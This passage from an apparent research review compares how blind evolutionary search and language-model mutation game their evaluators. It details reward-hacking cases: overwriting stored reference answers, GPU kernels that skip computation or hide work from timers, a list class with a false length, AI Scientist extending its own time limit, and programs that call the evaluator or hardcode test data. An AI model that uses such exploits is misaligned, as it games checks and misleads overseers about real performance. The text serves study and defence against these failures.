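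GenProg also produced programs that killed the process that started them, and programs that sent so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned the researchers about spam. Neither behavior would normally raise a score. Random edits to real software can have such effects, which makes it less surprising that one edit happened to delete the answers.

Another exploit arose when GenProg was repairing PHP, a programming language. GenProg's test wrapper and PHP's decoded a program's exit status differently, so a program that always crashed counted as having passed. Random edits can easily produce such a program because there are many ways to make a program crash.

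The endlessly sleeping programs are a less clear case. The evaluator limited each candidate's processor time to stop infinite loops, and these programs evaded the limit because a sleeping program uses almost none. But neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report what the programs scored, and a program that never finishes may never have passed a test. Lehman and colleagues add only that the GenProg researchers eventually dealt with all these problems by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

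### Small steps and wide targets

The table gives the likely route to each of the main exploits, inferred from the scoring rules and encodings.

| Exploit | Changes probably needed | Did partial versions score? |
|---|---|---|
| Tall creatures that fall over | Many small ones | Yes, with every increase in height |
| Pole that somersaults | Many small ones | Yes |
| Twitching swimmers | Many small ones | Probably, with every increase in speed |
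| Carbon atoms on one point | Many small ones | Probably |
| Networks that alternate | Few | Probably |
| Shrunken soft robots | Few, because of the encoding | Unclear |
| Overflowing aircraft brake | Few or none | No, more force scored worse |
| Very distant move | Few, because of the exponential | No |
| Empty list | One | Not needed |
| Deleted answer files | One or a few | Probably not |
| Sleeping programs | One or a few | Unclear |

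Blind mutation could reach most of these exploits either through a series of small improvements or with just one or two changes. Exploits in the second group were also easier to find if many different changes had the same effect.

Taylor and Massey's settings give a sense of how much this matters. They used 300 creatures for up to 100 generations and carried the top 20% over unchanged, so a full run tried about 24,000 new creatures. At a gaming rate of g, the chance of at least one exploit in N tries is

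1 − (1 − g)^N

With N = 24,000, the chance that a run finds the exploit reaches 50% when g is about 1 in 35,000. Suppose an exploit needs three particular changes, each of which turns up once in 1,000 tries. If all three must arrive together, g is one in a billion, and about one run in 42,000 would find the exploit. If each change raises the score and selection keeps it, the three take about 3,000 tries on average, even in a fixed order. Without partial credit, an exploit can still be likely to turn up if many variants of it work. A single variant that turns up once in a million tries is unlikely to appear in a given run, but with thirty such variants, the chance of finding at least one is close to 50%.

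Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici came across the effect of width, the share of the search space that a solution takes up, in an experiment that involved no gaming. They evolved the connections between light sensors and wheels in small robots to see whether the robots would arrive at a well-known design that steers smoothly towards a light. Many robots reached the light by spinning in loops instead. When Watson and Ficici analysed the possible settings, they found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the search space, while smooth steering needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. Spinning was also more robust. Blind mutation produces common solutions more often than rare ones, and the same is true of exploits.

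A search can also reach a loophole through ordinary progress on the task. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a network to play the Atari game Q*bert by randomly changing its weights. The network found a way of completing the first level after which the game failed to move on and kept awarding points. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Triggering the bug took a specific series of moves that would be hard to find by chance, but most of them were presumably good play that earned points anyway, so only the last part of the series had to be found by luck.

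Blind search isn't strictly limited to these routes. In an experiment with digital organisms, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded organisms that could perform a complex operation, which was to test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. The operation evolved in about half of the populations, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, the line of descent included a mutation that halved fitness but allowed a later mutation to complete the operation. A search can therefore get past a drop in score if the lower-scoring candidate survives long enough. An exploit could arise the same way, though none of the gaming cases clearly did.

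### Failures that nobody wrote up

Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people. This is an informed impression from people who have seen many of these searches. Their collection has no figures on how common surprises are, though they suggest surveying researchers to find out. The collection also can't include exploits that nobody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good too soon, and Krcah found his somersaulting poles by watching them, so a less spectacular exploit could easily have passed for success.

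Published papers give little evidence of how often exploits occur, because researchers usually publish the final experiment and leave out the failed attempts. *Unshackling Evolution*, for example, reports how fast the final robots moved in 35 runs per experimental condition, each with 30 robots for 1,000 generations, or about a million evaluations per condition. It doesn't mention the vibrating robots or report how many earlier runs ended in an exploit.

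Taylor and Massey come closer to giving a rate. They write that populations got stuck on one-push swimmers "in many cases", but that simple scores still sometimes produced what they wanted. They give no counts, and they often checked a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting. Their account still suggests that gaming was a regular problem in this kind of work, which a collection of 32 remarkable stories could not establish.

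The same problem affects comparisons with newer systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a sequel with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. They argue that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the old failure modes. Their cases may show new kinds of exploit, but comparing the two collections can't show whether exploits have become more frequent, because both sets of editors chose memorable cases and neither has a count of ordinary runs from which to calculate a rate.

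## Loopholes found by language-model mutation

Programs that language models write also game their evaluators, and many of the exploits resemble ones that blind mutation found. Most accounts are again recollections from people who ran the systems. Alex Novikov, a member of the FunSearch team, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of exploits that the team "saw over time", without indicating how often they occurred. Bäuerle and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Bäuerle and colleagues call gaming "a frequent failure pattern". They logged every evaluation function and the resulting candidates, so it may be possible to count the cases, but they didn't publish a count.

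### Outputs that the evaluator mishandles

Some FunSearch programs returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected real numbers. FunSearch evolves Python code, and Python doesn't normally check the type of a value before passing it on, so the complex numbers reached the scoring code. Novikov doesn't explain how they raised the score. One possibility is that the evaluator added up squares and rewarded lower totals. Real numbers can't bring such a total below zero, but complex numbers can, because the square of i is −1. A blind operator could also produce such a program, because Python returns a complex number when a negative number is raised to the power 0.5, and changing one sign might be enough to make the number negative.

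Other FunSearch programs returned vectors that were all the same, which triggered an edge case in the scoring. The blind search that put every carbon atom at the same point did something similar.

One of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve reported that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. This takes only a few lines of Python, because the new class can inherit everything from the ordinary list and replace only the method that supplies the length. If an evaluator checked that every point in a list was valid and then used the list's length as the score, a list of three valid points could report a length of a billion and receive that score. Unlike in the cache-eviction exploit, where the evaluator never checked a list's length, a check here would have returned a false answer. The account is a single remark from one user and does not include the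 code or the score.

Georgiev and colleagues attribute some of the cheating they report in AlphaEvolve to evaluators that test a function at only some points. Such evaluators can miss large changes between those points. For example, the function cos(200πx) equals 1 at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, but −1 halfway between them. The shrunken soft robots exploited the same kind of gap in time, since their cubes sank into the ground between two steps of the simulator.

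It isn't clear that the language model found these gaps. For Georgiev's team, AlphaEvolve usually evolved search programs, each of which could try millions of mathematical objects before its time ran out. An ordinary numerical search inside such a program could have ended up exploiting a gap even if the model hadn't written the program to do so.

Georgiev and colleagues also mention exploits of unreliable answers from cheap language models, but give no example. Dharna and colleagues describe in more detail a search that fooled a learned judge. In a project called Rainbow Teaming, a language model mutated text prompts to find ones that made another model respond unsafely. A classifier scored each prompt by the probability that the response was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the archive. The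 researchers replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to fool.

Many exploits leave out most of the work. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined 600 logged searches on five tasks. In each search, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini proposed 200 changes. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them and scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored around 4,400. On another task, scheduling requests to a language model, some programs served only about 2% of the requests. GenProg similarly "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list.

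This study has counts, unlike the recollections. Of the 120 searches on each task, 3 ended with a transaction exploit as their best program and 22 with a program that ignored most requests. These are counts of searches rather than proposals, so they don't give the gaming rate directly. Counting exploits in the final population would also be misleading, because one discovery can have many descendants. In the worst transaction search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had its score. Most of these probably came from a single discovery.

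### Tampering with the problem or the answer

Novikov's list also includes programs that changed their input arguments or global variables. When Python passes a list to a function, the function gets the original, not a copy. So if an evaluator gives a program a network and later checks the program's answer against the same network, the program can delete any connections that would make its answer fail.

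Oved and colleagues found a similar weakness in a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers. The simulator calculated the price of each plan from network data that the program had submitted, without comparing it with the original network. In 2 of the 113 searches that they could re-run, the winning plan contained false network data, so the simulator calculated a fraction of the true cost. The plans did deliver all the data, so a check on delivery alone would have missed the problem.

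A program can also change the correct answer. One FunSearch evaluator compared each output with a reference answer in memory. According to Novikov, FunSearch "figured out the address of memory" where the answer was stored and changed the answer to make it easier to match. GenProg's nearest equivalent was the candidate that deleted the answer files. Deleting files doesn't depend on what is in them, whereas making an answer easier to match seems to require a specific change to a specific value. Novikov doesn't describe the code, though, so it's hard to say how precise the change had to be.

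In the best-known case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system in February 2025 that evolves faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The system gives several language models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts them to write new ones. An evaluator checks each kernel's output against a reference program and then measures the kernel's speed. The company reported speedups of 50 times or more on some operations. A Twitter user who tested the kernels discovered that some exploited loopholes in the evaluation.

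Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a statement from the same month, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said this happened "in a number of cases". Neither source gives the number. The team had checked its top kernels for exploits before the release but evidently missed this one.

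Sakana doesn't spell out the mechanism, but two other accounts of the same benchmark, KernelBench, describe a flaw that fits. It works like this:

1. The evaluator runs the reference program, which writes the correct result into a block of GPU memory.
2. That block becomes free, and the new kernel receives it as the place for its own output.
3. The kernel does nothing, so the correct result is still there.
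4. The evaluator finds the right answer and records a very short running time.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that passed without computing anything. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a language model on these tasks, adds that a kernel could pass after computing only part of the output. The fix was to run the new kernel before the reference program.

This exploit requires surprisingly little knowledge. Deleting the line that does the calculation is enough, and GenProg often deletes statements. Partial versions should also have scored well, since skipping any of the work would have made a kernel faster. A blind search that started from a working kernel could plausibly have found the same loophole.

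Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how much exploits can distort a result. An improved system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when the tasks with known flaws were left out. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. If these are simple averages, three or four kernels with false speedups of 100 times would account for the difference, so the drop doesn't show that exploits were common.

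Later kernels often inherit an exploit from earlier ones, as in the transaction searches. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore labels "original" and "inherited" gaming separately, and only the original cases count as new discoveries.

### Getting around limits and tests

The AI Scientist uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. It edits programs and responds to how they perform, though it isn't an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. When one experiment ran over, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script keep launching copies of itself until it crashed.

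The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such incidents happened "occasionally" while the system produced hundreds of papers. Doubling a number is also a typical blind mutation. Some of GenProg's programs also evaded a limit on processor time, by sleeping. The AI Scientist could change its limit only because the limit was in a file it was allowed to edit. Neither change is a clear case of gaming a score, since the relaunching script crashed and the extra two hours may have been used for real work.

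Other exploits depend more on knowledge of how software works. In FunSearch, the model wrote programs that called library functions it had not been shown, apparently inferring them from the libraries' names. GenProg, by contrast, can only copy calls already in the program. The Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that did their work in one queue of GPU operations while the evaluator timed another, which made them look almost instantaneous. The lab reports this as something models do on KernelBench in general and doesn't say whether an evolutionary search was involved.

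Language models can also write the test data into a program. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), the candidates were harnesses, the software that gives a language model its prompts and tools. Runs with one method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly produced harnesses with the crash pattern of the test problems written into them. These harnesses were right often enough for the search to accept them, but the improvement didn't carry over to other problems. Blind mutation produced a similar case in the network that ignored food and poison and relied on their strict alternation.

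A model with web access can also look up the benchmark's answers online. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, counts this as one of three main forms of gaming. The researchers couldn't turn off web access because some tasks were about searching the web. None of the blind searches had access to anything similar.

### Which exploits recur

Most of the main types turn up with both kinds of mutation:

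| Type of exploit | Blind mutation | Language-model mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or degenerate output | Empty list, carbon atoms on one point | Identical vectors, 3 of 300 transactions |
| Gaps between checks | Robots that sank between time steps | Functions that were negative between test points |
| Values the evaluator misreads | Overflowing brake force | Complex numbers, a list with a false length |
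| Tampering with the answer | Deleted answer files | Altered answer in memory |
| Avoiding a time limit | Sleeping programs | A longer limit |
| Predictable test data | Networks that alternated | Hardcoded crash pattern |
| Guessed library calls | No known case | FunSearch programs |
| Work the timer misses | No known case | GPU kernels |

The loopholes in the last two rows require knowledge of a library or a programming platform. So does the list with a false length, although blind mutation also found a loophole of that type. The program had to use the exact name of Python's length method, in a class that otherwise behaved like a list. By contrast, complex numbers, identical vectors and kernels that do nothing can all arise from small mistakes, and a language model may well have produced them that way.

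The two empty cells are only weak evidence that blind mutation can't produce such exploits, because few of the blind anecdotes involved ordinary software.

### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve users about three risks. One is that if the score is a weighted sum of several measures, the search may improve one measure and neglect the others. Google recommends lowering the weight of the improved measure, and finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs.

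The next risk arises when users subtract a penalty for breaking a rule:

score = result − w × penalty

Breaking the rule raises a program's score whenever it improves the result by more than w times the penalty. If it adds 10 to the result and the penalty is 4, the program gains 2 points when w is 2 and loses 2 when w is 3. Google recommends making w much larger and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever they score.

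The last risk is that a program finds inputs that the evaluator scores wrongly, such as numerical edge cases or leaked test data. Google recommends fixing the random seeds, so that a program gets the same score every time, and checking the winners on fresh data. The fresh data matters because fixed seeds also make the test predictable, much like the alternating food and poison.

The guide also lists some general precautions:

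- reject programs that contain certain Python commands, such as `os`, `eval` and `setattr`
- check that the code outside the editable blocks hasn't changed
- run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs
- be suspicious of programs that finish within microseconds
- keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see

Most of this advice would also make sense for blind mutation. In 1994, Sims could have used the advice about penalties. But hiding the scoring code, or including a warning that some solutions are invalid, makes a difference only if the mutation operator can process text.

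The precautions would miss some of the known exploits. The list with a false length needs none of the forbidden commands and would report the same length twice. Identical vectors and most complex numbers would also pass. Catching these exploits requires an evaluator that checks the type and content of what it receives. Google gives no figures on how often users run into these problems or how well the precautions work.

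### A richer medium or a better-informed operator

Novikov thinks that asking a language model for code and then running it is "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than evolving more restricted kinds of objects, because code can attack the system that runs it. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that loopholes in tests of AI agents are an especially acute problem when models can write and run code.

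Both of these are claims about the medium, meaning the kind of thing that evolves. But the medium and the operator have mostly changed together. The classic blind searches evolved bodies, numbers and small networks, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve Python programs. A simple comparison of old and new exploits therefore can't show whether the language model made the difference. It helps to look at all four combinations:

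| | Bodies, numbers or text | Executable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Blind mutation | Creatures that fell over | GenProg's deleted answer files |
| Language-model mutation | Prompts that fooled a classifier | FunSearch's altered reference answer |

A candidate's ability to attack the evaluator's surroundings seems to depend mainly on whether the candidate is a program or only data that another program reads. GenProg's candidates were programs, and they could delete files through blind mutation alone. Sims's creatures were data for the simulator, so they could not have deleted a file under any mutation operator. The prompts in Rainbow Teaming came from a language model, but they could affect the classifier only through the text it read.

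The programming language and the design of the evaluator matter too. GenProg repaired programs in C, where a variable declared as a decimal number can't hold a complex number. FunSearch's program could exploit the reference answer because it could reach the memory where the answer was. The exploit would have failed, whoever or whatever wrote it, if the program had run in a separate process without access to the answer.

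Novikov's account also gives a reason not to credit the language model too much. He says the models used at the time were "very simple" and had no advanced knowledge of the mathematical problem. He attributes FunSearch's success on that problem to hill climbing, the gradual accumulation of changes that raised the score. The large number of attempts and selection may have contributed as much to FunSearch's exploits as to its discoveries.

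But the medium can't explain every exploit, such as the list with a false length. Even a short version needs at least twelve particular symbols in order, and an incomplete version scores nothing. An operator that picked each symbol at random from 100 options would write those twelve about once in 10^24 tries. A language model's training data contains many such classes, and the model can write one in a single step. For exploits like this, what the operator learned in training almost certainly matters, although the evidence that they occur in evolutionary searches is still mostly anecdotal.

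Another way to isolate the operator is to keep the tasks and evaluators the same and change the language model. Oved and colleagues did this for some of their tasks. With GPT-5-mini, 3 of 120 transaction searches ended in an exploit, compared with none of 118 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the two models were equally likely to produce the exploit, all three exploits would still come from the same model about one time in four, so the result is little evidence of a difference between them.

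The evaluator had a more obvious effect. It validated every output in Oved's 120 circle-packing searches, and none of those searches ended in an exploit. Ishibashi's unchecked runs on the same kind of problem reached a score above 10^10. The teams also used different models and search methods, but a validator that rejects overlapping circles would have prevented that score with any model or method.

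## Whether language models find loopholes faster

Blind mutation and language-model mutation find many of the same types of loophole, but one may find them sooner. A search uses proposals, time and money before it finds its first exploit, and an operator that needs fewer proposals can still take longer or cost more.

### Proposals, hours and dollars

Suppose each proposal has probability g of being an exploit, regardless of what came before. Let E be the expected number of proposals up to and including the first exploit. The search makes one proposal, and with probability 1 − g it is back where it started, so

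E = 1 + (1 − g)E

and therefore

E = 1/g

A few unlucky searches pull this average up. Half of all searches find an exploit within about 0.69/g proposals.

The next example is invented. It uses the gaming rates from the earlier table, 0.000001 for blind mutation and 0.01 for a language model. When evaluation is almost instant, the blind search runs 10,000 trials a second. The language model takes ten seconds to write each proposal, which costs 70 cents. Computer time costs 5 cents an hour, and both searches try one candidate at a time.

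| | Blind mutation | Language-model mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected proposals to first exploit | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Time if evaluation is almost instant | 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Time if each evaluation takes a minute | About two years | About two hours |
| Cost if evaluation is almost instant | 0.14 cents | $70 |
| Cost if each evaluation takes a minute | $830 | $70 |

The language model needs 10,000 times fewer proposals, but blind search is ten times as fast when evaluation takes almost no time. The two take equally long when an evaluation takes about a thousandth of a second, and they cost the same when it takes about five seconds. Between those points, the language model finds the exploit sooner but costs more. Extra machines shorten the search without changing its cost. With 1,000 of them, the blind search would take about 17 hours instead of two years and would still cost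 $830.

The price per proposal is realistic for a coding agent, a language model that can also read files and run programs. In one set of circle-packing runs, Ishibashi and colleagues spent $391 on an average of 568 candidates, or 69 cents each. With OpenEvolve, which calls the model once per candidate, they paid 2 to 16 cents each.

Real evaluations are often slow. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that took about four days per task on 16 GPUs and used about $2,500 worth of language-model calls. Most of the running time was spent evaluating candidates. With an evaluator that slow, a blind search could not make up for bad proposals by making many of them.

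*FrugalEvo* (2026) proposes a measure of speed per dollar, based on how quickly the best score rises with spending on the language model. It suits comparisons between language-model systems, but blind mutation would look free because it uses no language model. An early exploit would also count as efficiency, because it raises the best score.

Even "per proposal" is an ambiguous measure, because one proposal can involve several attempts. Ishibashi's coding agents could run the evaluator and revise a program several times before submitting it, so one proposal might include a small search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which compares language-model mutation with random mutation, counts a language-model step as one mutation even if the model needed several retries to write a valid program.

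The formula also assumes that proposals are independent, but language models tend to repeat themselves. Suppose half of all searches had a gaming rate of 0.02, and the other half had a rate of zero because the model kept returning to the same harmless ideas. The average rate would be 0.01, but half the searches would never find an exploit.

In an evolutionary search, it makes sense to time the first exploit, because selection can copy it immediately. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the rewards it earns, needs a different definition of when exploitation begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses the first of two consecutive checks at which an exploit's frequency is at least five percentage points above its starting level. This avoids counting errors that the evaluator was already making before training.

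### Exploits that need two changes

Blind mutation finds an exploit that needs several changes far sooner if partial versions raise the score, as in the earlier three-change example. When an exploit needs two changes, each with a probability of 0.001 per trial, the search takes about 1,000,000 trials if the halfway version doesn't raise the score and isn't kept, but about 2,000 if it does and is.

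Suppose a language model writes both changes together once in every 100 proposals. Per proposal, it finds the exploit 10,000 times as fast as blind mutation if one change alone earns no credit, but only 20 times as fast if it does. Only the evaluator differs between the two cases. In the second case, blind mutation running at 10,000 trials a second would also get through its 2,000 trials in a fifth of a second, before the language model had finished its first proposal.

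In the bug-fixing test that Lehman and colleagues ran in 2022, random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs. The test is a real example of the case without partial credit. The correct function adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by two. The first four bugs were misnamed variables in the sum, and the fifth changed the two to a three.

The comparison in "Evolution through Large Models" was fair to random mutation. Random mutation changed individual nodes in the program's tree, which suited these bugs because each was one wrong node, and its mutation rate was tuned by hand. It had no successes in 100,000 tries with all five bugs, which suggests a true rate below 1 in 33,000. The language model, which was tiny by current standards at 300 million parameters, did about as well with four misnamed variables as with one. Its success rate dropped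 only when the fifth bug, which was of a different type, was added. In a second test, on a quadratic formula, adding a second bug sharply reduced random mutation's success rate but did not affect the language model's.

The language model could apparently correct the four misnamed variables more or less as a single mistake, while random mutation had to make four separate corrections by chance. One undefined name is enough to crash a Python function, so a partial repair would have passed no extra tests, and selection could not have favored it.

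This is strong evidence that language models can make several coordinated changes at once, but the test measured the success rate s, not the gaming rate g. The language model also had the instruction "Fixed bugs" and a comment in the function describing what the correct version should return, and it wouldn't usually have such help with an exploit. It might find exploits that are common in the training data, such as writing the expected answer into the program, as easily as it fixed the bugs, but a flaw peculiar to one evaluator might be harder to find.

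### From working programs to exploits

There is a simple argument that language models should reach exploits sooner:

1. Language models propose working programs more often than random mutation does.
2. Exploits are working programs.
3. So language models reach exploits sooner.

The first premise is mostly right, but it depends on the model and the prompt. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee et al., 2023) compared a language model's edits with conventional ones in a search for faster versions of existing software. With a medium-length or detailed prompt, more of the language model's patches passed the unit tests than conventional ones did. With the simplest prompt, none of the language model's patches passed, often because the software couldn't parse the suggested code. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but the wireless study found that smaller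 models often failed to implement good ideas correctly.

Brownlee et al. also found that the largest speed-up, 508 milliseconds, came from a conventional edit, while the language model's best was 395 milliseconds. An operator can therefore produce more working programs without producing the highest score, which matters for finding loopholes because exploits are often outliers.

The second premise depends on what "working" means. GenProg's exploits included a PHP program that always crashed and a sorting program that returned an empty list. Neither worked in the ordinary sense, and a model that has learned to write sensible code might produce such programs less often than random deletion does. If "working" means only that the evaluator accepts the program, the second premise is true by definition. The first premise would then need new evidence, because language models learn from useful code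 and a faulty evaluator also accepts programs that do nothing useful.

Even with both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Let w be the probability that a proposal works, and x the fraction of working proposals that are exploits. Then

g = w × x

The premises include a higher w for language models but nothing about x. Suppose random edits work 10% of the time and a language model's edits work 90% of the time. The language model reaches exploits sooner only if its x is more than a ninth of the random operator's. So the argument needs the unstated premise that language models don't avoid exploits strongly enough to cancel the advantage of their higher w.

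The formula also limits how much of a language model's advantage can come from a higher w. If random edits work 10% of the time, a higher w can make a language model at most ten times as fast, because w cannot exceed 100%. An advantage of 10,000 times would have to come mainly from a higher x, meaning that the language model's working programs are much more likely to be exploits.

### Whether language models avoid exploits

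Some models clearly do little to avoid exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues come closest to measuring g directly in an evolutionary search. In their checked runs, a separate agent inspected each candidate and removed exploits from the pool of parents. Later candidates couldn't inherit a detected exploit in the usual way, so most flagged cases were probably new discoveries. One of two OpenAI models wrote the evolving programs, and in some runs the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

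| | GPT-5.2-Codex with database | GPT-5.2-Codex without database | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per run | 568 | 338 | 87 with database, 101 without |
| Flagged as exploits | 16.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Expected proposals per exploit | 6 | 13 | Unknown |
| Cost per exploit | $4.25 | $15 | Unknown |
| Running time per exploit | About 9 minutes | About 46 minutes | Unknown |

The invented figure of 0.01 looks low compared with these rates. However, the rates come from only two runs per condition and rely entirely on inspections by the cheaper model. The agents also worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, so they had more information than many mutation operators get.

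The smaller model may have produced no exploits because it didn't find any, rather than because it avoided them. It wrote about 376 candidates in the checked runs, so its true gaming rate was probably below 1%. Ishibashi and colleagues take the difference between the models as a sign that more capable models game more. This fits their data, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

AlphaEvolve's users had similar trouble with exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues gave them a critique agent that checked each experiment for known weaknesses before the search began. The agent caught many common weaknesses, but exploits still often emerged during the runs.

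Models also write exploits when the task gives them no reason to look for any. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a program that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for Cloudcast, the task about sending data between cloud servers on which Oved's team found plans with false network data. The program searched the list of currently running functions for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use those functions to score its own options and return the best one. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. The researchers found these exploits by reading programs and don't report how often they occurred.

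Whether a language model refuses to exploit loopholes seems to depend heavily on how the request is worded. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated systems of rules covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Models often refused when asked outright to hack a system and find a loophole, but they almost never refused when asked to get a high score under the same rules, and many of the strategies they then produced exploited loopholes. A typical mutation prompt is much closer to the second request.

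Training also makes a difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. These rates come from a benchmark for using software tools, not from an evolutionary search. The review warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, so it would be wrong to average these figures with Ishibashi's. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the hidden premise holds for some models and may fail for others.

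### Swapping one operator for the other

A few experiments have replaced language-model mutation with random mutation inside the same system. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) did this for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Normally, a language model changes the form of each formula, and a numerical optimiser then fits the constants. The comparison replaced the language model with a standard operator that swaps a random part of the formula for another random part.

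Over five runs on each of two problems about the motion of an oscillator, the language model's formulas had a lower average error. The comparison isolates the effect of the mutation method, but it doesn't measure time or cost. Rossetti and colleagues didn't count exploits in either version, so it measures progress on the intended task.

They did notice an exploit in LLM-SR, a rival system that also uses a language model. The task was to find a formula for an oscillator's acceleration from its position and velocity. LLM-SR sometimes returned

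acceleration = gradient(v, 0.002)

which takes the recorded velocities and calculates how fast they change from one time step to the next. Acceleration is by definition the rate of change of velocity, so the answer is almost perfectly accurate and reveals nothing about the forces on the oscillator. On the first problem, its error was about 30,000 times smaller than that of LLM-SR's next best formula.

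This type of shortcut won 1 of 20 runs on the first problem and appeared in the final formulas of 6 of 20 runs on the second. Each run generated 1,000 formulas, so if the shortcut always wins once the search finds it, the gaming rate is roughly 1 in 19,000 proposals on the first problem and 1 in 2,800 on the second. Both are much lower than Ishibashi's rates. EvoMO-SR never ended with the shortcut in 40 runs, which is unlikely to be luck. Its prompt called for short formulas that capture the underlying physics, which may have helped.

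In *Evolutionary thoughts*, Jimeno Yepes and Barnard (2025) show how well a blind search can do just by trying many programs. They evolved small programs that had to work out from examples whether to reverse a list or leave it unchanged, or whether to sort it in ascending or descending order. In some runs, a language model wrote up to 30 of the starting programs and also mutated the best program in each generation. All runs lasted 1,500 generations. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples over ten runs.

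| | Reversing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, population of 3,000 | 80% | 89% |
| With language model, population of 3,000 | 100% | 92% |
| Blind, population of 300,000 | 100% | 100% |

The language model helped when populations were equal, but blind search with a hundred times as many programs matched it on one task and beat it on the other. Jimeno Yepes and Barnard could run such a large population because they wrote a fast evaluator for these tiny programs. They don't compare running times or costs, and most mutations were random even in the runs with a language model, so the language model didn't fully replace random mutation. The results show that the trade-off between good proposals and ones that take little compute exists in practice, at least for solutions that don't exploit loopholes.

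### Evolution against plain sampling

SocioHack is more relevant because it counts loopholes. For its main test, Liu and colleagues collected 32 real regulatory systems in which people had found loopholes that authorities later closed. They removed the amendments and had a model write strategies for scoring well under the old rules. A second model then judged which of the known loopholes each strategy exploited. The second model agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 cases.

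Each method had 60 attempts per system. One-pass sampling drew all 60 independently. In the evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, the language model combined and mutated high-scoring strategies. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each method had matched after its first few distinct discoveries and after all 60 attempts.

| Strategies counted | One-pass sampling | Evolutionary prompting |
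|---|---|---|
| First | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| First 5 | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| First 10 | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| Full budget | 53.8% | 53.4% |

Evolution started well ahead of sampling but had lost its lead by the end. Its starting population came from one-pass sampling, so selection among those samples, as well as mutation, may have contributed to the early lead. On 20 systems with planted loopholes, sampling was slightly ahead on the first strategy, with 26.2% against 25.0%, but evolution finished ahead, with 52.4% against 44.2%. EvoPrompt's strategies for the historical systems scored worse for feasibility than those from two other methods, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it made up some of the institutional details.

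The same language model wrote the strategies in both methods, so these results only test whether adding evolution speeds up a language model. Testing whether a language model speeds up evolution would require comparing it with a version that uses blind mutation.

In this field, which method leads often depends on when the comparison stops. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares three strategies for language-model evolution and reports that their ranking changes with the budget. On one task, the strategy that was worst with a single run was the best with forty. How the budget is measured also matters. When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed exploits from the results, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. If evolution adds so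 little on most tasks, the language model's own proposals probably account for most of the improvement, and they may account for most of the exploits too.

A model can also be slow to find its first loophole and still find most of them. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on SocioHack and varied the penalties for bad outcomes such as a suspended account. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the models found most of the known loopholes even when penalties were 20 times the normal level.

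### Agents with instructions to cheat

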